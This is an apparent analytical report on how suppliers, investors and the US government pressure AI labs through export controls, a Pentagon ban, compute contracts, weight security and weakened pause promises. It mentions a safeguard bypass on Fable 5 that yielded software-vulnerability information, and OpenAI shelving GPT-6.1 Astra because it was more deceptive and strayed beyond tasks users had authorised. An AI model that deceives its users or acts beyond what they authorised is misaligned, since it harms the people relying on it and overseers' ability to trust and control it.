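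Amazon reportedly triggered the export controls. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, summarised press reports that Amazon's researchers had tested Fable 5 after its release and found a way round its safeguards, which let them obtain information about software weaknesses. Amazon took the finding to the White House, and the export controls followed. Some reports suggested that Amazon had told Anthropic first. Whether it did matters a great deal for judging Amazon, but the reports left this unclear.

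The government blames Anthropic's reaction more than the flaw. In June a senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that Anthropic had refused to pull back a model after the government learned that someone had got round its safeguards. He said the company was under export controls within two hours (Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). If Michael's account is right, Anthropic might have avoided the controls by withdrawing the model, regardless of what Amazon had done.

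Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said that users could find them with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without bypassing a safeguard. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. They argued that defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software, so taking the models offline hurts defenders too. Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, but the executives' support makes its argument more believable.

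Amazon's motives are also in dispute. The charitable explanation is that its researchers were alarmed and thought the government should know. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases", because the two companies sell competing models. Dion Hinchcliffe, another analyst, thought Amazon would not suffer much if the leading lab stumbled, since Amazon was already losing the AI race.

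Amazon's financial stake in Anthropic counts against the cynical explanation. Amazon had put $5 billion into Anthropic's funding round 15 days before the controls, and by Roytburg's account, Anthropic had provided more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. Sabotaging Fable 5 would have been an expensive way to help Amazon's own weaker models. Amazon is large enough that a security team could have reported the flaw without asking the people who manage the investment, which would explain the episode without malice or a calculation of profit.

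Under responsible disclosure, security researchers normally report a flaw privately to the company that made the product and give it time to fix the problem, often 90 days, before telling anyone else. Chris Wysopal, who co-founded the security company Veracode and signed the executives' letter, told Roytburg that this was also the normal way to handle flaws in a model's safeguards. Amazon gave Anthropic far less time. If Amazon's researchers first tested Fable 5 after the launch, Anthropic had at most three days' warning before the controls. A shorter deadline can be reasonable for an AI model, because anyone can exploit a flaw in a public model at once and the developer can change the model centrally. Telling the government also differs from telling the public, since officials could keep the details secret. But if Amazon went to the White House without telling Anthropic, that is hard to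 defend as ordinary disclosure.

It was not leverage in the usual sense either. Roytburg does not describe Amazon asking Anthropic for anything or threatening its access to compute. Other companies with skilled researchers could have tested the model and taken their results to Washington. Amazon would have been using leverage if it had tied its silence to something it wanted, such as a better price or a change in Anthropic's policy positions. Messages between Amazon, Anthropic and the White House might show whether it did.

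Anthropic could still learn from what happened. Amazon has engineers who know Claude well, and the government took their report seriously. Anthropic now has a reason unrelated to chips to avoid annoying Amazon. It also has a reason to test its safeguards more thoroughly before a launch, which safety advocates would welcome.

### The Pentagon's ban

The government had already tried to punish Anthropic in February. Nolan reported that the Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits in its contract, which barred using Claude to run fully autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. It thought AI was not yet reliable enough to run such weapons, and it considered mass surveillance a violation of Americans' rights.

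The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not restrict military operations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic builds some of its restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas.

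On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military", in the words of the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic, but it used a law that it had rarely used before, as the legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out.

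Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Section 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's actions on 26 March | Declined to suspend the designation on 8 April |
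| Main ruling | 27 August: the government acted unlawfully | 25 September: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's views on AI safety | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon thought essential |
| What happened next | The government's appeal against the March ruling was on hold in September | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to hear the case again |

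By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

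The judges disagree about the government's motive. If the appeals court is right, the government punished Anthropic for a safety commitment, its promise about how it would let customers use its model, and if the district court is right, for safety advocacy as well. Anthropic kept both limits, although it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a large loss to keep a promise. But the Pentagon was a customer, and Anthropic could replace its money far more easily than Amazon's data centres.

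### How Anthropic's suppliers responded

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so a ban on business between Anthropic and defence contractors would have covered them. None of them dropped Anthropic, and in early March each said that its customers could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request that the San Francisco court temporarily block the designation. Nvidia was more detached. Huang said in late February that he hoped Anthropic and the Pentagon would reach an agreement, but that it would not be the end of the world if they failed.

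In April, industry trade associations (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. TechNet, whose members include Amazon and Google, published the brief. The associations had good reason to help even if they did not care about Anthropic's limits on weapons, because the Pentagon could use the same law against any of their members.

The suppliers also kept making deals with Anthropic, which announced a large agreement with Google and Broadcom on 6 April and another with Amazon on 20 April. By then the San Francisco court had blocked the ban on contractors, which made the deals less risky. Amazon and Google were also protecting their investments and their sales of Claude, so their conduct does not show that they approved of Anthropic's position.

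The suppliers may have been less supportive in private than in public. Reuters reported in early March that some of Anthropic's investors were urging it to calm the dispute, and that Amodei had discussed the matter with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. A lab would be expected to talk to its main cloud supplier when the government was threatening to separate them. Anthropic did not give up its limits, whatever Jassy advised.

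### How a government can press a lab through its suppliers

Hegseth's order could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer did. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft had followed it literally, they would have had to stop renting chips to Anthropic, which would have struggled to run Claude for anyone. In April, the appeals court described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but that description would not have fitted a ban that cut off Anthropic's compute.

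A long contract does little to protect a lab from this kind of pressure, because commercial contracts rarely oblige a company to break the law. A government order can give a supplier a legal excuse to stop delivering capacity that it could not otherwise cancel. Buying from several American cloud providers does not help much either if one government order binds them all.

The suppliers might have resisted the order for commercial reasons. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for cloud work worth up to $9 billion in total. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon alone is about 12 times as large. On those figures, Amazon would have lost less by giving up the Pentagon than by giving up Anthropic. But the comparison leaves out other ways the government can hurt a cloud company, including antitrust cases, decisions on power lines for data centres and the loss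 of other agencies' contracts.

In court, the Justice Department gave the Section 3252 designation a much narrower scope than Hegseth had given his ban. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department said the designation would apply only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project, and would not stop contractors from using Claude for other federal work or for commercial customers. On that interpretation, Amazon could keep renting chips to Anthropic. But the broader ban stood for 27 days before the court blocked it, and a cautious supplier might have paused a new deal during that time.

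The government can also press a supplier by using something else the supplier wants. Nvidia needs export licences to sell its better chips to China, so an official could hint that the licences would come more easily if Nvidia were less generous to a lab the government found troublesome. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this. If someone did, the lab would see only that its chips were late, and might blame Nvidia.

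Restricting a lab's models is simpler, as the June episode showed. Asked in October whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, Michael said they were and added that the executive branch had many other tools. He also mocked companies that ask the government to stop them from building something dangerous. Michael is one of the officials responsible for the government's relationship with the labs, so his remarks give any lab a reason to be careful about what it says. For Anthropic, fear of the government may well be a stronger reason for silence than fear of Amazon or Nvidia.

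### Open threats and silence

Nearly all of these episodes involve Anthropic. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI was Microsoft's offer of jobs to Sam Altman and his staff after the board dismissed him in November 2023. The offer made it much easier for employees to threaten to leave, and the board soon gave way. Microsoft had used its money and compute to influence who ran a lab. But Emmett Shear, who led OpenAI for a few days after the dismissal, said the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The episode is therefore better evidence that a supplier can affect a lab's leadership than that it will punish a lab for its views on policy.

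A few cases without retaliation cannot rule it out in future. Suppose outsiders knew for certain that no supplier had punished Anthropic after five separate acts of open disagreement. If suppliers punished such acts 45% of the time, and each case was independent, all five would still go unpunished about one time in 20. So five cases are enough to reject the idea that suppliers nearly always retaliate, but not the idea that they sometimes do.

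Labs also choose which disagreements with suppliers to make public. Anthropic's managers presumably considered how Nvidia would react before they criticised it, and they may have dropped other criticisms that seemed too risky. If so, the public disagreements are the least risky ones, and the suppliers' mild response to them is weak evidence of how suppliers would have responded to the others.

SpaceX is an unusually good case in which to look for self-censorship, because it became a supplier suddenly and owns a lab, xAI, that Anthropic's staff have criticised. In July 2025 Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly called it reckless of xAI to release its model Grok 4 without documenting any safety tests. Someone could compare how often Anthropic's staff made such criticisms before and after May 2026. A sharp drop would suggest that they were holding back, unless xAI had started publishing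 better safety reports.

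## Do compute contracts weaken safety commitments?

A compute contract can make a safety commitment harder to keep even if the supplier never asks the lab for anything. A lab that runs its models in rented data centres lets another company's staff work near its weights. If it has agreed to pay for chips for years, it must keep paying while it pauses training to fix a safety problem. If it has licensed its models to a supplier, it may be unable to withhold a risky one. Competition can weaken the same commitments, because rivals gain when a lab slows down or spends more on security, so a weaker commitment alone doesn't show that a supplier influenced it.

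### Why weights in a rented data centre are hard to protect

A lab can encrypt its model's weights while it stores them or sends them over a network, but the machine running the model has to decrypt them before its chips can use them. Someone who controls the machine's basic software, or who can open the case and attach a probe, may be able to copy the weights. In a rented data centre, the cloud company installs that software, employs the technicians and keeps the records of who entered the building.

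Cloud companies can limit their own staff's access to customers' machines and data. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that employees cannot log in to a customer's machine, and NCC Group, a security company, found no gap in that design in a 2023 review. Confidential computing goes further by encrypting data whenever it leaves the processor, so a technician who taps the memory sees only encrypted data. It can still fail against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used equipment costing less than $1,000 to watch memory traffic in such servers and extract secret keys. A lab also has to trust that the cloud company set up the machines as promised.

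Theft matters for safety because a thief could run the model without the lab's safeguards. Most labs' safety policies therefore include a promise about security.

### How Anthropic's promises changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to make it unlikely that non-state attackers, including industrial spies, could steal a model that substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe. It also said its contracts with companies that distribute its models must bind them to the same or similar safety measures, including security.

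Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still listed "corporate espionage teams" and Anthropic's own employees among the attackers that its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards had to stop. But it excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have access to systems that process model weights or can request that access. Previously, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

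Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level was widespread misuse, and that people misusing a model were more likely to get round its safeguards than to steal its weights. It also said that few employees would be able to steal them. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with the ASL-3 safeguards. The timing suggests that Anthropic narrowed the promise to be sure of meeting it at launch. If so, pressure to release on time explains the change better than pressure from Amazon or Google, especially as the exclusion also covered Anthropic's own engineers.

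The table compares three versions of the policy.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of weights | Protection against non-state attackers, including industrial spies | The same, except for insiders with access to systems that process weights | Keeps the existing ASL-3 protections; recommends stronger ones for the whole industry |
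| Cloud and distribution partners | Contracts must bind partners to similar safety measures | Anthropic must document how models in a partner's environment meet the standard | No separate rule; an Anthropic official checks major contracts against the policy |
| Pausing | Will pause if safety measures fall behind | Will pause training if security falls behind, but may lower its standards if a rival ignores them | Will delay in some situations that depend on competitors |
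| Money for a pause | Will manage its finances to support one | Must prepare procedures and staff for one | No promise |

Anthropic's first policy was the most specific about partners, although Anthropic had far fewer of them in 2023. The latest policy would also require less of a cloud company in another respect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry protect models that can automate AI research against sophisticated state-backed attackers, but it exempts companies under a credible safety regime from having to treat one another as threats to their weights. If governments created such a regime covering Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic would not have to defend its weights against them.

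### The criticism on LessWrong

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) argues that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to stop corporate espionage teams. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write. Anthropic ran Claude in many data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Habryka reasoned that all three companies might have such teams. He argued that an executive at one of them could order a team to copy the weights and give it almost unlimited access to the machines. He thought a competent team would then succeed without much trouble.

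Habryka inferred Anthropic's arrangements, without inside knowledge, from the regions where cloud providers sold Claude and from a paper in which Anthropic described better protections that most data centres did not yet use. He published his post the day Anthropic announced its deal with Microsoft, whose security he trusted less than Amazon's or Google's.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models, with no exceptions for clouds. He would not discuss particular partners. When Habryka asked whether this meant a determined executive at a cloud company could not get the weights, Clinton answered that the May 2025 change had dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said more directly that the policy did not cover this threat.

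In Habryka's post and its replies, he and Karnofsky then disagreed about who counts as an "insider". Habryka took the word to mean people who work for Anthropic, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would have the relevant access. He estimated that counting data-centre staff would raise the number to between 2,000 and 3,000. Karnofsky thought it natural to include outsiders with authorised access, and expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber them. He later said he had been thinking of people authorised to use the weights themselves, although the policy refers to access to the systems that process them. He thought other people who could log in to the same machines would find the weights quite difficult to copy.

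Habryka has the better reading of the text. A promise to stop corporate spies is much weaker if it leaves out the three companies best placed to spy, which also train competing models. But he did not show that anyone could have taken the weights, and there is no public evidence that a cloud company has tried.

He also thought an attempt was unlikely. He gave a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka replied that if 30% of Microsoft's value depended on having the best model, and stealing Claude's weights made this 10 percentage points more likely, the theft would be worth 3% of the company. With a 10% chance of getting caught, Microsoft would gain on average if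 being caught cost it less than 30% of its value. Hodak answered that a theft would almost certainly be a serious crime and would send executives to prison. Habryka replied that executives under enough pressure sometimes commit such crimes, citing Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Amazon and Google have a further reason not to try, because a theft would damage Anthropic, in which both own large stakes.

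Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy. The next version, in February 2026, dropped the list of attackers. Outsiders now rely mostly on the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and Anthropic may remove details from these if a contract with another company requires it. A contract with a cloud supplier could therefore make it harder to check whether the weights are safe with that supplier.

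No supplier needed to ask for any of this. A lab that stores its model weights in another company's data center cannot honestly promise that nobody at that company could take them, at least until the hardware improves. Anthropic has a commercial reason to store its weights with Amazon and Google even when it has enough compute of its own, because their cloud platforms handle nearly half of its sales.

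### What OpenAI and Google promise about security

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for models that could greatly help people cause severe harm. It describes protections such as limiting each employee's access and using outside auditors, but does not say whether a cloud company's staff count as possible thieves. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could hardly promise to keep the weights from Microsoft.

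Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a scale from RAND, a research organisation, with five levels of security against attackers ranging from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The September 2025 version recommends level 2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for those that could fully automate AI research. Google keeps most of its model weights in its own data centres, where the technicians are its own employees. It could therefore make a firmer promise than a lab that rents data centres, but it presents these levels as recommendations. In the February 2025 version, Google warned that its adoption of the safety measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

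Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute and Google rents very little, yet in 2025 Anthropic was more specific about which attackers it would stop. Owning data centres evidently does not lead a lab to promise more about security.

### What a six-month pause would cost

Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for most of its capacity whether or not it trains a new model, so it would still owe that money if it found a serious safety problem and stopped training for six months. In October 2026, Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

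The cost depends on how many contracts are counted and when the payments fall due. Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month, or $7.5 billion over six months. If the full $800 billion were spread evenly over ten years, six months would cost $40 billion. Anthropic has since published its actual payment schedule, under which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

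| What Anthropic would owe | Over six months | Share of $131bn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First SpaceX agreement only | $7.5bn | 6% |
| $800bn spread evenly over ten years | $40bn | 31% |
| Real schedule, year to September 2027 | $35bn | 27% |
| Real schedule, average from October 2027 to December 2030 | $59bn | 45% |

A pause in the next year would therefore cost slightly less than the even spread suggests, but one towards the end of the decade would cost much more. Some of these payments are conditional or fall under contracts that either side can end. Once Anthropic can use the 90-day exit clause in the SpaceX agreement, it could pay for three months instead of six, though it might not get the capacity back.

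Anthropic has also raised more money since the summer. Two days before its shares began trading, it was offering about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would bring in $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Added to the $131 billion, that would reduce the bill for six months in the coming year to about 19% of its cash, so the company can afford a pause of that length.

A pause in training would also lose Anthropic less than the full $35 billion bill, because it could use the chips for something else. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development and $2.4 billion on compute for serving customers, Kahn reported. At that ratio, about $28 billion of the $35 billion would pay for research. Pausing the next model would free only some of those chips, since safety research and smaller experiments need chips too. Most of the freed chips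 could run existing models for customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it was buying more at high prices. If it had paused training that summer, it could have used the freed chips to serve customers and bought less.

A pause would be far more expensive if customers were leaving. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute, or 58 cents of every dollar of revenue. If a rival released a better model during a pause and Anthropic's revenue fell by 30%, it would spend 83 cents of every dollar on compute if its contracts fixed the bill at $9.9 billion, compared with 58 cents if it could reduce the bill in line with its sales.

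Compute contracts add to competitive pressure because a fixed bill makes losing customers to a rival more dangerous. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments, according to Kahn. Such warnings tend to be overcautious, but this one is the most direct published evidence that Anthropic's contracts give it a reason not to slow down.

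Even so, much of this pressure would exist without a supplier. A lab that built its own data centres would have spent the money in advance or borrowed it, and would want to keep the machines busy. The main difference under take-or-pay rental contracts is that Anthropic has no building to sell and can't delay the next payment. The exit terms it has disclosed for its main cloud contracts do not include a right to suspend payments for a safety pause. One might expect a lab that took its pause promise seriously to ask for that right, although a supplier would probably charge for it.

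### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic said it would pause whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures. It also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" if one became necessary. A pause would not have hurt its commercial partners much, because the policy said they would keep access to the models they already had.

Anthropic removed the general promise on 24 February 2026. It gave three reasons in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026): its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone would struggle to meet the strictest requirements. It cited RAND's judgement that the highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic did not mention suppliers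 or compute contracts in the announcement.

The new policy also says that a company that pauses alone may let less careful competitors set the pace. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company gave Business Insider similar reasons, "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

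A company that dropped a promise to suit its suppliers would be unlikely to admit it, so stated reasons are weak evidence and timing is more useful. Anthropic had agreed to large deals with Google and Microsoft in late 2025, so it already had new bills to consider when it changed the policy. But it signed its largest contracts after the change. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he had been pushing for it for about a year, which means he began well before the late 2025 deals.

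Anthropic had already made its promises conditional on competitors in October 2024, when it added a footnote to its policy that allowed it to lower its standards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without similar safeguards. The 2023 policy had allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and said that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous.

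Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research group, at first reacted badly to the 2026 change but came to see it more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they argue that Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the footnote to avoid pausing, or drop it and explain why. They think the third was best, and that the second would have rewarded Anthropic for playing down the danger. They point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

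They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking its earlier public promise would have embarrassed the company more than publishing a risk report that admits the danger. They also think other labs may copy the weaker promise but not the new reports.

Some critics think Anthropic misled people about how firm the old promise was. One of them, replying to Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments. He thinks the Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, is oversimplified but not wrong.

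Anthropic's July 2026 policy still commits it to delay a "highly capable" model, one that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor near that level has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Anthropic (2026) also says on the policy's web page that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

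These conditions depend on what competitors do, and none of them mentions money owed to suppliers. They may soon matter, because Anthropic told investors in November that it could be close to the threshold. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would let outside evaluators into its offices even if other labs didn't, but would adopt the rest of Amodei's plan for slowing AI only if the whole industry did. He adds that, in the prospectus, Anthropic describes AI that improves AI as central to its business and warns that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

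In November, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, even though it had large compute payments to make. On the published schedule, about $8 billion falls due in an average six weeks. The payments did not prevent this short delay, but the company could use the chips for other work in the meantime. Only a delay of many months, at a time when Anthropic had more computing capacity than its customers needed, would show how much the contracts restrain it.

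Google has no outside cloud supplier to pay, so if contracts were the main reason labs avoid promising to pause, it should have made a firmer promise than Anthropic. Instead, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, Google made its measures depend on what others did. Semafor reported that Demis Hassabis has suggested no company can slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The three labs get their compute in very different ways, but all of them made exceptions based on what competitors do, so competition is the better explanation for the weaker pause promises.

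### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's models

Suppliers have had a more direct effect on who controls a finished model. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, it received a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. If OpenAI decided not to release a model through ChatGPT, Microsoft might still want to put it in Bing or Office.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft confirmed this in 2024, after the New York Times reported it. OpenAI's supplier had bypassed a safety procedure that OpenAI relied on. Microsoft was trying to catch up with Google in search at the time, which helps explain why it hurried, but its licence allowed it to do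 so using OpenAI's model.

OpenAI's agreements also contained a clause about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point, so the board could withhold the most powerful systems from OpenAI's largest investor. OpenAI presented this as a way to protect its mission.

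The clause was probably weaker than it looked. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately tied AGI to a system capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, the board could not have used the clause to withhold a dangerous model that was incapable of earning that much. Declaring AGI would also have started an expensive dispute with Microsoft, which supplied nearly all of OpenAI's compute.

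The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft took away much of OpenAI's remaining power to withhold technology from Microsoft. An independent panel of experts must now verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products last until 2032 and include models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails that the companies did not describe publicly. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. In their announcement, the companies counted models meant only for internal use as part of that research.

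Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud, though they normally appear on Azure first. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technical progress, so declaring AGI would no longer end those payments.

Microsoft's own interest is the obvious explanation for the loss of the AGI clause, which gave OpenAI the power to withhold its most advanced models. Microsoft had built products on OpenAI's models and did not want to lose access to them because of a decision by OpenAI's board. Competition is a poor explanation, because OpenAI's rivals gained nothing when Microsoft kept its rights for longer, and keeping the clause would not have slowed OpenAI down.

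Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI are the strongest case of a supplier weakening a lab's control over its own models, but Microsoft's leverage seems to have come at least as much from being an investor as from being a supplier. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose against profit. Microsoft's existing contract and large investment gave it a strong position, even though OpenAI had found other cloud suppliers by then. Microsoft also gave up its right to the first chance to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity.

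### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has since held back a model despite these contracts. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

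OpenAI did not release the model, although it had reasons to. It had large compute bills to pay and was competing closely with Anthropic and Google. Microsoft, a large shareholder, could also have used a better model in its own products.

OpenAI's decision to hold back the model cost its suppliers little. They charge for capacity whether or not OpenAI releases a particular model, and fixing a model takes more compute. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because businesses do not want an agent that deceives them or acts without their approval. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned. That month, OpenAI said its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

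There is no public evidence that Microsoft pressed OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra or asked to use it. The published summary of their October 2025 agreement gives Microsoft some rights even to models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, but it does not say whether Microsoft could offer its customers a model that had failed OpenAI's safety tests. If the full contract allows that, OpenAI's decision to shelve such a model would protect the public only if Microsoft also chose not to offer it.

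## Would more suppliers make labs freer?

A lab that can buy compute elsewhere has less to fear from any one supplier. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used this reasoning in March 2025 when it decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. CIO Dive quoted the CMA as citing recent changes that "reduce OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute". Diversification, which means spreading compute over several suppliers or chip types, may therefore make labs freer, though suppliers are often less independent of one another than they seem. Having more suppliers could also make it harder for governments to see who is training powerful models.

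### How another supplier changes the bargain

A new supplier can help a lab before the lab buys much from it, because the lab can threaten to place its next order there. The threat is strongest when an existing contract is about to end.

Spreading orders also reduces what each supplier would lose by cutting off a lab. The hypothetical cloud company that owned 10% of a lab would lose $5 billion by cutting it off for a year. A supplier with no shares in that lab and a tenth of its $10 billion of orders would lose only about $200 million in rent if it refilled 80% of the idle capacity. The smaller supplier could carry out a threat at a much smaller loss, but the lab would also have much less to fear from it.

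Having more suppliers helps a lab little when they all want the same thing. A know-your-customer rule would cost every cloud company money, so a lab that angered one by supporting the rule could not switch to a friendlier one. But Google and Amazon have less reason to punish a lab for opposing Nvidia on export limits, because they design competing chips. New suppliers can also give a lab more subjects to be careful about. Anthropic had little commercial reason to avoid criticizing xAI's safety record until it began renting chips from SpaceX.

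### Measuring how concentrated a lab's supply is

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. They normally apply it to the sellers in a market, but it also works for one lab's purchases. A lab with a single supplier scores 100², or 10,000. A lab that buys 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its compute from four suppliers scores 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. By that standard, this lab's purchases would count as highly concentrated even with four suppliers.

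The score depends on which level of the supply chain it is calculated for. Suppose the suppliers with 40% and 20% both rent out Nvidia GPUs, the other two design their own chips, and TSMC makes all the chips.

| Level | Shares | Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| Chip designers | 60, 30, 10 | 4,600 |
| Chip manufacturers | 100 | 10,000 |

Using four suppliers does not make the lab any less dependent on TSMC, which manufactures the chips for all of them. If an earthquake or a blockade stopped TSMC's factories, the chips already in data centres would keep running, but all four suppliers would stop getting new ones.

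Anthropic's contracts are also more concentrated by chip type than by supplier. The index for its disclosed commitments to Broadcom, Google, SpaceX, Amazon and Microsoft is about 2,200 by supplier. By chip type, it is about 3,800 if Google and Broadcom provide only TPUs, Amazon only Trainium, and SpaceX and Microsoft only Nvidia GPUs. These figures are rough because the contracts run for different periods and the SpaceX figure is the maximum under a contract that either side can cancel.

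Across the whole market, chip supply is also more concentrated than cloud supply. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, estimate that Nvidia has over 90% of the market for specialised AI chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have nearly three-quarters of cloud computing. Nvidia's share adds more than 8,100 to the index, while the three cloud companies would add about 1,900 if their shares were equal. The figures predate the largest TPU and Trainium deals, so Nvidia's share may have fallen since.

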